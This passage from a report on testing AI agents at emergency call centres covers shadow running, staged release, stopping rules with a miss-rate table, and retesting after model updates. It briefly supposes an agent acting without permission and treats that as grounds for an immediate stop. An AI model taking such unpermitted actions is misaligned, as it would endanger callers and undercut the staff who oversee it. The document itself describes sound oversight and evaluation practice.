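In shadow running, the agents receive live data, but people make every decision and the agents' output has no effect. Experts then review the cases where the agents and the staff disagreed, without knowing which choice came from whom. They should also review some cases where the agents and the staff agreed, because both may have been wrong. Shadow running is safe and fairly realistic, but callers never talk to the agents, and nobody sees what the agents' decisions would have led to.

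Staged release has to fill that gap. A centre can extend the agents' hours gradually, as San Diego County did, or alternate weeks with and without them to get a fair comparison. It should decide in advance which results would make it stop the rollout, because leaders can press on despite warnings, as Louisville's did after a forecast of late buses.

A rule that stops the system at the first missed emergency would often stop a system that is better than current practice. Suppose the centre would accept a miss rate of 1 percent but not 5 percent. The table shows how likely two possible rules are to stop the system within its first 100 emergencies.

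| True miss rate | Stop after one miss | Stop after three misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 8% |
| 5% | 99% | 88% |

The three-miss rule separates the two systems much better, but three people have to be misjudged before it takes effect. A line with 50,000 calls a year also needs about five months to receive 100 emergencies. The centre therefore needs faster warning signs, such as longer waits to reach a person or dispatchers rejecting more proposals. If an agent acts without permission, the centre should stop the system immediately, regardless of the statistics.

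Pilots usually have extra staff, who may correct problems that would cause harm later. Reid and colleagues point out that these corrections can hide coordination failures. Before the final stage, the centre should run for a while at the staffing level it intends to keep.

### After a model update

Reid and colleagues say that any agent needs a new test after a software update. The other agents on its team need one too, because they will receive different messages from it. The centre can keep a fixed set of calls, planted errors and bad days for these tests, along with some cases that the supplier has never seen.

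The average score isn't enough to judge an update. Suppose the old version passes 950 of 1,000 cases and the new one passes 960. The new version may pass 40 cases that the old one failed, but fail 30 that the old one passed. If most of those 30 are calls about strokes, the centre should keep the old version.

The count of emergencies also has to restart with each new model, because a clean record with the old model is weak evidence about rare errors in the new one. If the supplier replaces the model once a year, a centre that takes 50,000 calls a year sees only about 250 emergencies with each version. Even with no misses in that year, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 1.2 percent. Twelve such centres could lower the bound to 1 in 1,000 within a year if they all used the same version and reported every miss to each other.
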